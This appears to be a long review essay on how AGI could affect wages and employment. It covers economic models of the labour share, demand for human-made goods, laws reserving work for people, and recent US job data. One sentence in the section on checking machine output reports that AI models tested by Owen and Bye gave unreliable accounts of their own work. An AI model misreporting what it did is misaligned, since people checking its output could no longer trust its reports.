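Here Q is the total stock of compute, and A is the output that one more unit of compute produces. The sum converts everyone's labour into the compute that would replace it. Workers add the most output by doing the task with the highest α among those they can do, and their wage is A times that α. In the haircut example, A is $400 and the highest α is one-twentieth, so the wage is $20. After the machine improves, the highest α falls to one-hundredth and the wage falls to $4.

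In this economy, people who do supplementary work that has not been automated earn less than the value of the compute that could replace them. Employers leave the work to people because plenty are available at that pay. They would automate it if pay were higher. A job that only people do therefore does not necessarily pay well.

In the 2003 model of Autor and colleagues, computers made non-routine human work more productive, so each hour of it became more valuable as computers got cheaper. In Restrepo's model, human work and computing contribute to output separately in the long run, so another data centre raises output without changing wages.

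That is why the labour share falls to zero. Suppose an economy's workers together do work that would otherwise take 100 units of compute. If the economy has 100 units of compute, workers receive half of all income. With 900 units they receive a tenth, and with 9,900 a hundredth, although each worker's pay is the same in all three cases. Restrepo puts the capacity of all today's computers at about 10^21 operations a second, and cites an estimate that it could one day reach 10^54. Eight billion brains at 10^18 operations a second each, the top of the range he uses, total less than 10^28.

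These figures suggest that the decline could take a long time. Compute would have to double about 23 times to match those eight billion brains, or 13 times if a brain performs only 10^15 operations a second. But a machine can get the same result as a brain with less computing. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, note that adding two numbers takes a computer one operation, while a brain probably uses the equivalent of billions. If engineers find similar shortcuts for the tasks still left to people, α and wages fall, as happened with the barber.

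Restrepo also reaches a more cheerful result, that total wages after AGI are at least as high as before. If one worker in a hundred, from every trade, moved to a zone without AGI and produced things the old way, they would make and earn what they used to, since output there is proportional to the number of workers. The rest of the economy would lose their contribution, which in a competitive market equals their current wages. Competitive markets already arrange production efficiently, so the move cannot raise total output. The workers' current wages must therefore be at least as high as their old ones.

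The argument is valid, but its conclusion is more limited than it seems. It concerns the total, so some groups can lose a great deal while others gain more. It makes its comparison with an economy that has no compute at all, not with today's economy, in which computers have already raised many people's pay. It also assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. A zone without AGI would need farmland and energy, and data centres might outbid it for both. Restrepo acknowledges this problem, but answers that AGI would also help to expand the supply of land and energy. He adds that wages plus the income from such resources would rise in any case, because people own those resources just as they own their labour. But land, unlike labour, is owned very unequally, so a tenant with no savings could lose wages and gain nothing from higher rents.

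How wages change on the way to that long run depends on whether compute or algorithms limit automation. If compute is scarce, firms automate each task only when they have enough compute to make it worthwhile. Workers move gradually to the remaining tasks, and total wages rise throughout. If algorithms are the limit, compute is plentiful and firms automate a task as soon as somebody works out how. Workers whose tasks nobody can yet automate may then earn large premiums, which vanish when firms automate the last of those tasks. Restrepo expects the real path to combine the two.

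Employers may also take longer to replace teams than individuals. Imas and colleagues give the example of a coder who scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer who scores the reverse. They measure a firm's competence by averaging its members' scores for each skill, then combining the averages in a way that penalises weakness. A coder working alone has a competence of 1.8, but an equal team of coders and writers has a competence of 5. An AI system that scored 3 at both skills would be more competent than either worker alone but less competent than the team. However, human firms stop gaining from size because people struggle to coordinate. If AI systems learned to coordinate without that limit, large AI firms could suddenly push human firms out of the market.

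### If some physical work can never be automated

The labour share falls to zero only if both of Restrepo's assumptions hold. The first is that machines can do every task with a finite amount of compute, and the second is that compute will keep growing. He defends the first in broad terms. For physical work, he counts the energy that machines use along with the compute, and he argues that enough compute could make up even for a missing human touch. As evidence for the second, he cites the long record of growth in computing power.

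Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, changes these assumptions for physical work. He divides the economy into cognitive and physical tasks and supposes that at least one essential physical task has an infinite α, which means that no amount of compute can replicate it. Output is

Y = (cognitive work)^(1−β) × (physical work)^β

where β, between 0 and 1, measures how important physical work is. As computers take over the cognitive part, people end up doing the physical part, and they receive the share β of all income for good. Their pay also rises with output. If β is one half and compute grows by a fifth each year, with the number of workers constant, output and wages grow by about 10 per cent a year. For a care aide, that would be a better refuge than any in the record of past automation.

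In Bara's model, a lasting labour share depends entirely on physical work taking infinite compute to replicate, or on a ceiling to compute. Bara says he is relaxing an assumption that all tasks take the same amount of compute, but Restrepo's α already differs between tasks. If physical work takes a large but finite amount, the labour share still falls to zero, only later. Bara's own numerical example assumes that an hour of physical work takes 10 million times as much compute to replicate as an hour of cognitive work, and that compute grows by 22 per cent a year. Computers can do all the cognitive work after 11.5 years, and the labour share settles near one half until about year 92, when they can do all the physical work too and it falls to zero.

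The date depends heavily on how fast compute grows. If compute doubled every year, the gap would close in about 27 years. Bara's example also covers the equivalent of only half a million full-time workers, and a larger workforce would take longer to replace. For somebody aged 40, a delay of 92 years is as good as permanent, and even 27 years would cover the rest of a working life. But the claim that human abilities will always provide a refuge requires the cost to be infinite. Arguments for limits in principle, such as Hodgson's and Lucas's, concern judgement and logic, and give no reason to think that no machine could ever bathe somebody. Bara suggests limits on energy and reaction time as possible reasons, but doesn't show that either is absolute.

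Labour can also keep a share of income if people remain necessary for making the machines. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models an economy in which workers help to produce both AI and ordinary goods. While firms adopt AI, the pay of workers whom it can replace falls with the price of AI. Their pay then settles at a constant fraction of national income and starts rising again. Workers whose skills complement AI gain throughout. Labour's share stays above zero because of the assumption that producing AI continues to require people, which is doubtful if AI systems can do every task, including AI research.

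### How wages could collapse

Susskind accepts that some tasks would remain for people, but thinks there could be too few of them to keep wages up. In his models, machines gradually take over more types of task, displaced workers crowd into the few where they still have a comparative advantage, and wages can fall to zero. He contrasts this with a more hopeful model by Acemoglu and Restrepo, in which the economy keeps creating new tasks that suit people, and notes that its good outcome depends heavily on that assumption.

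Wages do not have to fall as the set of tasks that only people can do shrinks. Korinek and Suh show that the effect depends on how fast automation advances relative to investment. Their model divides all work into very small tasks and ranks them by how much compute a machine needs to do them. Machines can do the tasks below a threshold that rises over time, and on those tasks one unit of capital (machines, buildings and so on) can do exactly what one worker does. Only people can do the tasks above the threshold.

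Suppose an economy has 100 workers, 1,000 units of capital and 100 equally important tasks. If machines can do only 50 of the tasks, capital is plentiful in those and labour is scarce in the rest, so wages are high. Now suppose machines can do 95. If all the workers crowded into the other five tasks, each would have 20 workers, while each automated task would have only about 10.5 units of capital. Some workers would then produce more by moving to automated tasks, where a worker is worth no more than a unit of capital. Since workers can move between tasks, everybody's wage falls to that level. With these quantities, this happens once machines can do about 91 of the tasks.

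Wages can rise for a long time before they fall. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, again with ten units of capital per worker, wages climb until machines do about 80 per cent of tasks and then drop by about 85 per cent. Workers in such an economy could see their pay rise for decades with no sign in the figures that it would later fall.

Investment pushes wages up, because more capital makes the remaining human work scarcer and so more valuable. With the values Korinek and Suh use for saving, productivity and other factors, and an endless supply of harder tasks, wages keep rising as long as the set of tasks only people can do shrinks by less than 18 per cent a year. Wages grow fastest when it shrinks by 9 per cent a year. If it shrinks by more than 18 per cent, capital cannot grow fast enough to compensate and wages collapse.

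The two economists simulate four scenarios. For the two that end in AGI, they base the timing on a 2023 statement by the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton that AGI might arrive in 5 to 20 years.

| Scenario | Automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Machines take 1 per cent of the remaining tasks each year and never finish | Rise roughly in line with output, which grows by about 2 per cent a year |
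| Baseline AGI | Machines can do every task after 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do every task after 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Machines take many tasks quickly, but a long tail remains human | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

"Collapse" here means a fall to what a unit of capital earns, not to zero. With the starting values that Korinek and Suh chose, a worker's wage falls from about 1.4 units of output to 0.5, a loss of nearly two-thirds. Output growth in the baseline AGI scenario eventually reaches 18 per cent a year, so the economy could easily support its workers. If AI also speeds up scientific progress, all kinds of income rise, including the reduced wage. Slowing automation would also help workers, but the economy would give up a growing share of its potential output.

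Scarce natural resources make the outlook worse. When Korinek and Suh add a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals or land, and give it a tenth of all income, wages collapse even under business as usual. They peak after about 10 years, and after 25 years a worker earns no more than a unit of capital. The resource limits how much investment is worthwhile, so capital can't grow fast enough to keep up with automation, however many hard tasks remain. Restrepo's result about total wages has the same weak point. Including a scarce resource seems more realistic, since people and data centres both need land and energy.

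People who expect a collapse often compare workers with horses after the car. Horses could still pull carts as well as before, and in principle there was always some task at which they lagged machines least. But in most places their work was no longer worth the cost of feed and stabling, so owners kept fewer of them. The world has about 40 per cent fewer horses than in 1890, and Europe about 90 per cent fewer. Many of the remaining horses are kept for pleasure.

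The comparison with horses is good evidence that comparative advantage does not guarantee a living. It is weaker as a forecast for people, who can own shares, vote and tax the owners of machines. Income from shares or taxes could keep everybody comfortable, but it would not make work a refuge. Alex Imas also replies that people, unlike horses, are customers who may want to buy from one another. People could in principle also withdraw into Restrepo's zone without AGI and trade among themselves as before. That would depend on who owns the land, just as horses could have carried on only with enough pasture.

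### Checking what machines produce

All these models treat a machine's work as equal to a person's once the machine can do the task. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that it is worth much less if nobody can tell whether the machine did the task properly. In their model, the useful amount of a certain kind of work is

human work + s × machine work

where s is the share of the machines' work that people can afford to check. The unchecked rest uses up resources and may look productive while doing harm. They therefore reject Restrepo's conclusion that the economy would not miss people.

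Two costs decide what happens to a task. Firms want to automate it if a machine costs less than a worker. They can do so safely if checking the result costs less than they are willing to spend on it. Catalini and colleagues write the cost of checking as

wage of the checker × time until a mistake shows ÷ experience of the checker

A faulty line of code may fail within milliseconds, but it may take years to find out that an investment was bad, and somebody has to be responsible for it in the meantime. Experienced people can often tell early that something will go wrong, but they also charge more. As compute gets cheaper, machines can produce more and more, while people can still check only a limited amount in a day.

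This gives displaced workers a possible refuge where the only thing they must do better than a machine is judge whether its work is sound. The evidence so far partly supports it, since the models that Owen and Bye tested gave unreliable accounts of their own work. Catalini and colleagues assume that human checking and machine work multiply each other, so checkers earn more when there is more machine work they can vouch for. Their checkers are in much the same position as the physical workers in Bara's model.

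But a scarce skill provides jobs only if employers pay for it. If checking a machine's work costs more than a firm will spend, the firm may use the work unchecked, especially if somebody else will bear the cost of a mistake. Catalini and colleagues expect experts to find work mainly where failure is expensive for the firm, as in healthcare, finance and defence. Even there, they expect experts to check only samples, because machines can increase their output much faster than people can gain experience. An office that replaces twenty clerks with software may employ nobody to check its letters if a bad one costs little.

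The three economists also regard the human advantage in checking as temporary, and describe human supervision as "a transient state whose half-life shortens with every model generation". Tasks stay with people only while nobody can measure whether the work is good. Once somebody finds a reliable measure, a machine can do the checking too, as when software tests replace a programmer who reads the code.

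Two further processes reduce this advantage. People learn to spot mistakes through years of ordinary work, so when firms give junior work to machines, they stop training the people who would later check the machines' output. Experts who check that output also leave records of what they corrected and why. Developers can train the next system on those records, so the experts help build the systems that replace them.

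Catalini and colleagues argue that using one AI system to check another does not yet solve the problem, because similar systems tend to miss the same mistakes. They would rather strengthen human checking. Stricter liability would make firms willing to spend more on checking, and better tools would let one expert review more work. Simulators could give beginners the practice that junior jobs used to provide, much as pilots train in flight simulators. But they add that a machine can also learn any task that a simulator can reproduce perfectly.

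## Whether buyers and the law will insist on a human

A person who checks a machine's work keeps the job only while people remain better judges than machines. Workers chosen because they are human would be much more secure, since no improvement could make a machine human. That security depends on enough buyers preferring a human and being willing to pay for one, or on legislators requiring a human where buyers would not.

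### Why richer people might buy more from each other

The economist Alex Imas argues in his April 2026 essay *What will be scarce?* that enough buyers will insist on a human. He uses the term "relational sector" for goods and services whose value depends partly on a human having provided them. He includes the work of nurses, teachers, therapists, hotel staff, bespoke tailors and many others.

Imas argues that when machines lower the price of something, a household can buy what it bought before and have money left over, so its real income rises even if its pay does not. As people get richer, they spend a growing share of their money on different things, as they did when food became cheap. Imas expects many of these to be things that buyers want partly because a person makes or provides them. Machines could not make them cheaper without removing part of what buyers want, so they would stay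 expensive, take up more of people's spending and employ workers whom machines had displaced elsewhere.

Suppose a household spends $40,000 a year on things machines can make and $10,000 on other people's services. If the machine-made things halve in price, the same purchases cost $20,000 and the household has $20,000 to spare. If it spends $5,000 of that on more machine-made things and $15,000 on services, services rise from a fifth of its spending to half.

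Imas cites work by the economists Diego Comin, Danial Lashkari and Martí Mestieri as evidence that spending behaves like this. They estimated that income effects, meaning changes in what people buy as they get richer, explain over 75 per cent of past shifts between agriculture, manufacturing and services, and that changes in relative prices explain about a quarter. He also cites the American government's survey of household spending for 2022. The richest fifth of households spent about 4.3 times as much in total as the poorest fifth, and the ratio was much larger for eating out, entertainment and education.

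Richer households buy more services, but these figures don't show whether they want human service or only the meal. Restaurants would employ cooks and waiters today even if no customer cared about human service, because machines cannot yet replace them cheaply. The same doubt applies to the nearly 50 million Americans who, by Imas's count, work in education, care, hospitality and similar services. His best example of a business that could choose between people and machines is Starbucks, which automated more of its coffee-making, decided this was a mistake, and is now hiring more baristas per store. Its chief executive credited small details and hospitality, including handwritten notes on cups, with persuading customers to stay longer. But this is one company's account of its own strategy, and better seats may have mattered to customers as much as the baristas did.

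Imas also has a psychological reason for thinking that people will never have enough of relational goods. He draws on René Girard, a French theorist who held that people want things largely because other people want them. In an experiment with Kristóf Madarász, Imas found that participants would pay roughly twice as much for a product after learning that a random group of others could not have it. They were anonymous, so they could not have been showing off. Unlike an appetite for food, the desire to have what others lack can grow with income almost indefinitely.

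He thinks labour's share of national income may well shrink. He also limits the argument to rich countries, and worries about poorer ones that depend on making standard goods for export.

### New things to spend money on

Philip Trammell, head of economics at the research group Epoch AI, objects that the range of goods people choose from will change. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, he imagined a Mongolian long ago trying to predict how people would spend their money once machines had made them rich. The Mongolian knows about horses, yogurt, yurts and singers. Nobody needs a hundred yurts, so the Mongolian predicts that most of the money will go to singers. Instead, people invented many other things to buy, and singers' share of spending has stayed negligible.

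If Trammell is right, the household in the example spends its spare $20,000 on machine-made things that nobody sells yet, perhaps a drug that keeps people healthier, and services remain a fifth of its spending. In a comment under Imas's essay, someone who is evidently Trammell applies the point to the evidence on rich households. The rich have probably spent more than the poor on human performers since the Dark Ages, and people are now hundreds of times richer, yet the share of spending that goes to performers is still close to zero. So what rich people buy today is a poor guide to what everybody will buy when they are equally rich, because there will be more to choose from by then.

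This weakens Imas's comparison of households, because households in the same year can all buy the same goods. His historical evidence is stronger, because people moved their spending towards services during decades when companies were launching many new products. But a service, such as a film-streaming subscription, need not involve much human work. Both men cite the economist Joachim Hubmer, who found that higher-income households spend relatively more on labour-intensive goods, while technology has pushed down labour's share of income.

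Trammell adds that past automation was never complete. Even where machines do the final step, people have worked earlier in the supply chain, so wages still make up part of the price. He says that capital receives only about half of the value in American computer and electronics production once suppliers are counted. When machines can do everything from the mine to the shop, none of the price will go to wages. If all goods outside the relational sector reached that point, the labour share could be no larger than that sector's share of spending.

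Patel puts wages at about 60 per cent of national income today. That share could fall much lower without pay being low, as in Restrepo's model. But most income would then go to the owners of machines, and everyone else's earnings would depend on how much human service those owners chose to buy.

Patel at first thought that a world with trillions of robots must spend more on robots than on people, but then noticed that transistors are a counterexample. Their number has grown perhaps a trillionfold, yet the share of spending that goes to computing has been falling, because each additional transistor was worth less. Demand for computing could behave differently now, and Patel mentions that Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, costs more to rent than it did three years ago. So the disagreement between Imas and Trammell is about whether people will tire of what machines make faster than machines can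 offer them something new. Trammell's central prediction is that they won't, though he says it "could go either way".

Imas replies that singers are the wrong comparison. Machines could take over most of a doctor's tasks, but the doctor would still have a job in the relational sector if patients would pay extra for a person to deliver the diagnosis and support them. He also says workers are unlike the horses that cars replaced, because travellers cared about arriving and a horse was only one way to get there. His argument requires that people be part of what the customer buys, so that replacing the human makes the product worth less. He accepts that it fails if this loss of value is too small or occurs in too few jobs. Settling the question would require data, job by job, on what customers would pay for the same service with and without a human, and he says nobody has it.

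### What buyers pay when they know who made it

A few researchers have begun to measure this, mostly for art and entertainment. Imas and Graelin Mandel had people bid for art prints, varying how much AI had contributed and whether there was one copy or many. Being the only copy raised the value of a human-made print by 44 per cent and that of an AI-made print by 21 per cent. Imas concludes that buyers regard anything AI has touched as easy to reproduce, whatever the seller says about the number of copies. On Patel's podcast he went further and said the number of copies made no difference for AI prints, but his essay reports the 21 per cent gain.

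The print experiment is evidence of a market for unique human-made objects. It is less informative about nursing or teaching, because a patient does not value a nurse more when other people can't have one.

Other studies suggest that the taste for human work depends on what people are buying. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, describes 2021 research on goods that people use to express who they are. When spectacles were the same price, participants preferred machine-made lenses, which they expected to be more uniform, but overwhelmingly preferred human-made frames, because they wanted something unusual. They preferred a human to apply or remove a tattoo, but were much more open to a robot for the removal. At Columbia Business School, participants valued art labelled AI-made 62 per cent lower than art labelled human-made.

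People can hold such views without acting on them. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, tested this with 654 Americans and a short story about a professor struggling with the rise of AI, which GPT-4 had written in the style of Jason Brown. Half of the participants believed that Brown was the author, and the researchers told the other half that it was ChatGPT. Everyone read the same first half of the story, then stated how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up, and how many minutes they would spend copying out text, to read the ending. The researchers drew a price at random, and only people who had offered at least that much got the ending, so nobody gained by naming a false figure.

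Readers who thought a machine had written the story rated it 0.28 standard deviations lower, with the largest differences in authenticity, literary merit and atmosphere. But they offered only 1.1 per cent less money and 1.7 per cent less time for the ending, and both differences could easily have been due to chance. Afterwards, 36.6 per cent of participants said they would pay more for human writing. Within this group, those who saw the AI label rated the story half a standard deviation lower than the rest but offered about as much for the ending.

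Abel and Johnson note that their participants had already read half the story, so the label might still put people off starting one. Participants also chose in private, whereas some people pay for human work so that others will see them do it. These limits are fair, but the result is a strong warning against relying on surveys that only ask for opinions. In *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (2026), readers gave creative writing lower ratings when they believed that AI had written it or helped to write it, and the penalty survived several attempts to reduce it. Abel and Johnson found much the same penalty in ratings, but it did not make readers less willing to pay.

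Telling listeners that AI made a song can lower what they would pay for it. Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement (2026), in *When Music is Made by AI*, ran three studies with German-speaking participants. In the third, 1,248 regular listeners of pop and electronic dance music heard songs by people or by AI, and only some were told which was which. Listeners generally could not tell the difference. Those who were not told slightly preferred the AI songs and would pay as much for them, but those who were told liked the AI songs less and would pay less. In ProMarket (2026), the three researchers write that the drop came mainly from pop listeners. In their second study, which used only dance music, the label did not lower ratings. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Listeners engage less deeply with music labeled as AI*, the researchers Sarah Wu and Kevin Holmes found that an AI label weakens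 listeners' engagement even when a person composed the piece.

But few listeners pay by the song. Streaming brought in 69 per cent of recorded music revenue in 2024, and streaming services divide most of that money among artists and labels according to their shares of all streams. A million AI songs with one stream each therefore earn as much as one hit with a million streams. A subscriber who would pay extra for a human singer can act on that preference only by choosing what to play.

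The largest test of human and machine products in the same market concerns computer games. In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 296 people each design three short games by instructing an AI coding agent, and then bid for games that others had designed. A separate AI system also designed games, giving the same agent a single written instruction with no chance to test the result. Participants bid to play each game for at least a minute instead of the plain version it started from. Their bids averaged 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for the human ones. The researchers then recruited 180 people who worked in games, graphic design or online content. Their games also fetched less than the AI's when 549 new consumers bid.

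Half of the first group of consumers and two-thirds of the new ones were told whether a human or an AI had designed each game. Consumers who were not told offered 6.8 cents more for AI games than for human ones, and those who were told offered 6.0 cents more, a difference well within chance. Telling some consumers that their money would go to the human designer did not raise the offers either. Consumers later correctly remembered who had designed 93 per cent of the games, so they had paid attention to the labels.

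The comparison was fair in most respects and favoured people in several, but the human designers had used AI too. The label "human" therefore meant that a person had directed a machine, which may move buyers less than something made by hand. Each game also lasted only minutes and cost cents. Conlon and Schwardmann doubt that the result extends to stars in music or books, and say that buyers who got to know a particular maker might behave differently. The result is discouraging for ordinary commercial design, and it surprised the designers. Before they saw the AI at work, the amateurs had expected their own games to sell for 9 cents more than the AI's, and the professionals had expected 17 cents more.

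Tom Lane, Harry Pickard and Matthew Walker reported that consumers in an earlier laboratory experiment were indifferent between human and AI production. With Timo Heinrich, they then studied the question for two kinds of goods in *A Silver Lining?* (Hamburg University of Technology, 2026). The registered plan, *Valuing AI Art* (2026), describes auctions for art prints and for mugs with haiku on them. Bidders compete for each item in groups of four, with £12 each. Some know that a human created the design, and others know that AI did. To control for quality, the researchers planned to use only pictures and poems whose origin people could not guess, and to match human and AI items by how much other people would pay for them. Contrary to the earlier result, they predicted that the AI label would lower bids for both kinds of goods.

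In markets, unlike in experiments, nobody controls what buyers know. Fortune (2026) reports research by an economist named Zhang on smartphone apps. By April 2026 AI coding agents had increased the number of new apps by about 160 per cent, but fewer apps than before had attracted more than ten reviews. Users may like AI-made apps less. Another possible reason is that users have no more time than before but far more apps to choose from, so most would go unnoticed whoever made them.

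Buyers in these studies therefore paid more for a human mainly when they were buying something unique or personal, and even then not always. None of the experiments involved buying care. A client who has known an aide for three years may feel much more strongly about who provides the service than someone buying a minute of a computer game.

### How much the human has to be worth

Susskind sorts the reasons for wanting a human into three groups. The first is aesthetic. Visitors to the Sistine Chapel admire both the ceiling and the fact that a person painted it, and some people feel the same about a hand-tailored suit. The second is achievement. Chess has become more popular since computers overtook the best players, because spectators enjoy watching people push the limits of human ability. The third is empathy. A dying man may want someone to share his fear. A machine may recognise that fear,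 but Susskind sees no progress towards one that shares it.

Achievement can support only a few jobs, because spectators mostly want to watch the best. Empathy could support many more, though Susskind warns that people often confuse a service with the way it used to be provided. For instance, many shoppers gave up a friendly cashier for a self-checkout because they just wanted to pay.

Susskind doubts that anyone prefers a human so strongly that no improvement in the result could outweigh the preference. Few people would keep a doctor they liked if that doctor missed cancers that a machine reliably caught. Restrepo makes a similar point about therapy. A superhuman AI therapist could help so much more that a client would choose it despite missing the human touch. In his model, the preference for a human therefore raises the amount of compute needed to replace a therapist, but that amount remains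 finite.

Cost matters as much as quality. The median home care aide earns $35,800 a year, or about $18 an hour for 2,000 hours of work. If a robot could do the work equally well for $3 an hour, a family would keep the aide only if having a person were worth at least $15 an hour more to them. As the robot's price fell towards zero, that premium would have to rise towards the aide's whole wage. Aides with no better offers might accept less, in which case the preference for a person would save their jobs at lower pay.

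Tastes can also move towards machines. Susskind imagines listeners who come to value a piece of music because an AI system composed it, drawing on more human experience than any one composer could have. Today's experiments measure the preferences of people who grew up with human singers and shop assistants, and later generations may have different ones.

### Work that people think machines should not do

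Some people object to a machine in a job even when they expect it to do the work better. Friis and Riley (2025), in *Performance or Principle*, tried to separate this objection from doubts about quality. They asked 2,357 American adults to rate occupations from a list of 940, first given AI's abilities at the time, then supposing that it outperformed people at lower cost. Support for automation rose from 30 to 58 per cent of occupations. Much of the resistance therefore depended on performance and would fade as machines improved.

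About 12 per cent of occupations stayed off-limits, including caregiving, therapy and spiritual leadership. Friis and Riley measured how morally repugnant people found the use of AI in each job, on a scale from 1 to 7. Clergy scored 5.91, childcare workers 5.86, marriage and family therapists 5.64 and administrative law judges 5.62. File clerks, the kind of worker software is already replacing, scored lowest on the published list, at 2.17. The jobs people would protect tend to pay more and to employ larger shares of white workers and of women.

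Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* uses the term "moral friction zones" for jobs that AI may soon be able to do but that people still don't want it to do, such as school psychologist. It is uncertain how long people would keep rejecting AI in these jobs, because the respondents didn't have to pay more for a human. More than a third of the readers in Abel and Johnson's study said they would pay more for human writing, but the label made almost no difference to what they offered. Surveys may still predict legislation better than they predict purchases, because a voter can support a ban on AI therapists without having to turn down a cheaper service, and politicians take notice of what voters find repugnant.

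Philosophers have offered several reasons for such principles, which Susskind calls moral limits to automation. Some follow Immanuel Kant in holding that only rational beings can make moral judgements, so a machine could at best imitate one. Others think that somebody must be responsible for a serious decision, and that a machine cannot be. The philosopher John Tasioulas appeals to solidarity between a human judge and the person being judged.

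People also defend human decision-makers by pointing to results, for example by arguing that only a person can explain a decision. Susskind thinks such arguments will not last. A doctor who has to justify a diagnosis soon falls back on instinct and experience, and a machine may one day explain itself better. He believes that a moral limit on machines that rests even partly on results will give way once their results are good enough. People who care only about the process are the only ones with a reason to insist on a human however good machines become, and he expects extraordinary machines to make even that position harder to hold.

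A moral limit on what machines may decide does not require many workers, either. People may agree that a human should decide whether to fire a missile, sentence an offender or switch off life support, and still let machines gather the evidence, draft the options and carry out the decision. Most researchers also assume that people should decide what goals advanced AI systems have, but OpenAI said in 2022 that it planned to train AI systems to help with research on that question.

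### Laws that require a person

In August 2025, Illinois adopted one of the clearest laws reserving work for people. It allows only licensed professionals to offer therapy. They may use AI for scheduling, billing and notes, but may not let it treat clients directly or draw up treatment plans that they don't review. The state can fine offenders up to $10,000 for each violation.

Several authorities have reserved judging for humans too. In December 2022 China's Supreme People's Court told courts that AI may assist judges but must not decide cases in their place, however far the technology advances. The preamble to the European Union's AI Act of 2024 also allows AI to support judges but says the final decision must remain with a human. The Chinese rule comes closest to the purely moral limit that Susskind describes, since it makes no exception for a machine that judges better.

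Other laws give people a right to have a human involved in a decision. Under Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company or public body generally may not rely on automation alone for a decision with serious consequences, such as refusing somebody a loan. The rule has exceptions, including explicit consent, but in most of those cases the person can still ask for a human to step in. Since January 2025, California has required a licensed clinician to make the decision when a health insurer refuses treatment as medically unnecessary.

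These laws do more to keep a human involved than to preserve the number of jobs. An insurer that once paid fifty clinicians to read files can have software prepare every file and pay five clinicians to approve the results. A right to human review creates work only when somebody uses it. The Illinois law protects therapists better because it bars machines from the therapy conversation itself. But therapists who use software to write their notes can see more clients, so the state may need fewer therapists unless more people seek help.

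Customers can also legally leave the protected service. The Illinois restrictions apply to services that offer therapy, and they exempt self-help material that does not claim to be therapy. A lonely person can still confide in a general-purpose chatbot. If enough people find that sufficient, therapists will keep their legal monopoly but have fewer clients. Singers and writers have even less protection, because a song or a story can come from anywhere. An aide's work is easier to protect by law, because tasks such as bathing a client have to be done in person.

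Legislators sometimes require disclosure of AI and leave the decision to buyers. Friedrichsen and her colleagues think honest labels could preserve some of musicians' income, but they note that the EU's rules don't require a label on every use of AI. A producer can use it for lyrics or backing music without saying so, as long as a person keeps final control. Labels also protect workers only if buyers act on them, and the buyers of Conlon and Schwardmann's games did not.

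Rules that require a human can last a long time. Oregon banned drivers from pumping their own petrol in 1951 and did not lift the ban statewide until 2023, long after self-service had become normal in nearly every other state. The ban kept attendants in jobs that customers could have done for nothing, but it added only a few cents a litre, which drivers hardly noticed. Britain has moved faster on automated decisions, where the savings are larger. In 2025 Parliament relaxed a rule inherited from the EU, so that organisations can make many more of these decisions without a human, provided that people can still challenge the result.

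Insisting on human aides would cost much more than insisting on petrol attendants, and the cost would fall heavily on governments, since Medicaid pays for much of American home care. Friis and Riley's respondents would probably support a rule that kept robots from replacing aides, but legislators would have to fund it every year for a growing number of old people, even though cheaper machines were available.

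## What jobs and wages show so far

If human abilities that machines lack are an economic refuge, jobs that depend on them should be growing, pay in those jobs should at least keep up with pay elsewhere, and people who lose work to machines should be moving into those jobs. American data through November 2026 allow a rough check of all three predictions.

Employment and pay need to be read together. When customers want more of a service, employers compete for staff, and both employment and relative pay rise. When displaced workers move into an occupation and demand for its services stays the same, employment rises but pay falls behind that of other jobs. When workers leave for better jobs, pay rises while employment shrinks.

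### How the jobs rated safe have fared

*Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, compares Frey and Osborne's probabilities of automation with what happened to employment and pay from 2019 to 2024. It also uses a newer measure, the AI applicability score, which Kiran Tomlinson and colleagues based on 200,000 conversations that people had with Microsoft's Copilot in 2024. An occupation scores high if Copilot successfully helps with a large share of its work. Tomlinson's team listed the 40 occupations with the highest scores and the 40 with the lowest. Broady and colleagues matched 70 of these 80 to Frey and Osborne's ratings and to official figures on employment and pay.

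| Group of occupations | Change in employment, 2019–2024 | Change in average pay |
|---|---|---|
| High risk of automation (0.70 or more) | −3% | +26% |
| Moderate risk (0.30 to 0.699) | −6% | +21% |
| Low risk (below 0.30) | +8% | +22% |
| Highest AI applicability | +4% | +22% |
| Lowest AI applicability | −1% | +25% |

The low-risk jobs did better than the others, as Frey and Osborne would have expected. Employment of telemarketers fell by 51 per cent and of switchboard operators by 47 per cent. But each risk group's average counts every occupation equally, however few people it employs, so one unusual occupation can shift it. Employment of fashion and other models, whom Frey and Osborne rated at high risk, rose by 131 per cent. Without them, the high-risk group's average would have been a fall of about 6 per cent, the same as the moderate group's.

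The low-risk group is also less uniform than its average suggests. Copilot is useful in 12 of the group's 16 occupations, including writers, editors, economics lecturers and management analysts. Employment in those 12 grew by about 2 per cent on average. In the other four (oral surgeons, prosthodontists, ship engineers and supervisors of firefighters) it grew by about 27 per cent. Four occupations are too few to prove anything, but the split is consistent with Frey and Osborne's revised view in 2023, when they accepted that machines could do much creative and social work but not most physical work.

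Pay in the jobs rated safe rose by 22 per cent, slightly less than in the high-risk group even with the models left out. Broady and colleagues mention inflation as a possible reason for the wage growth, so some of these increases, perhaps most, may only have covered higher prices.

Employment in the jobs where AI is most useful grew by 4 per cent over the period studied, and Broady and colleagues suggest that AI may have helped these workers more than it replaced them. But employment in this group peaked in 2023 and fell slightly in 2024, so the growth came mostly before employers had much experience with chatbots. That period also includes the pandemic, which cut employment sharply in 2020.

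Data that end in 2024 also provide little evidence about the systems employers can buy now. In *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026) estimate that chatbots came into wide use at work in March 2023, reasoning models (which work through a problem in steps before answering) in January 2025, and agents (which carry out whole sequences of actions) in January 2026. They split the tasks in the government's occupational database into about 99,000 smaller pieces and had three language models rate each one for every generation of AI. The ratings covered how much time AI could save, whether it could finish the work alone, and whether a person kept an advantage through physical presence, trust, legal authority or expert judgement.

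On the resulting scale from 0 to 100, the average occupation's exposure was 27 with chatbots and 45 with agents. The share of tasks scoring 50 or more rose from 8 to 41 per cent. Most tasks that score high today were therefore not yet exposed when the Chicago data ended.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

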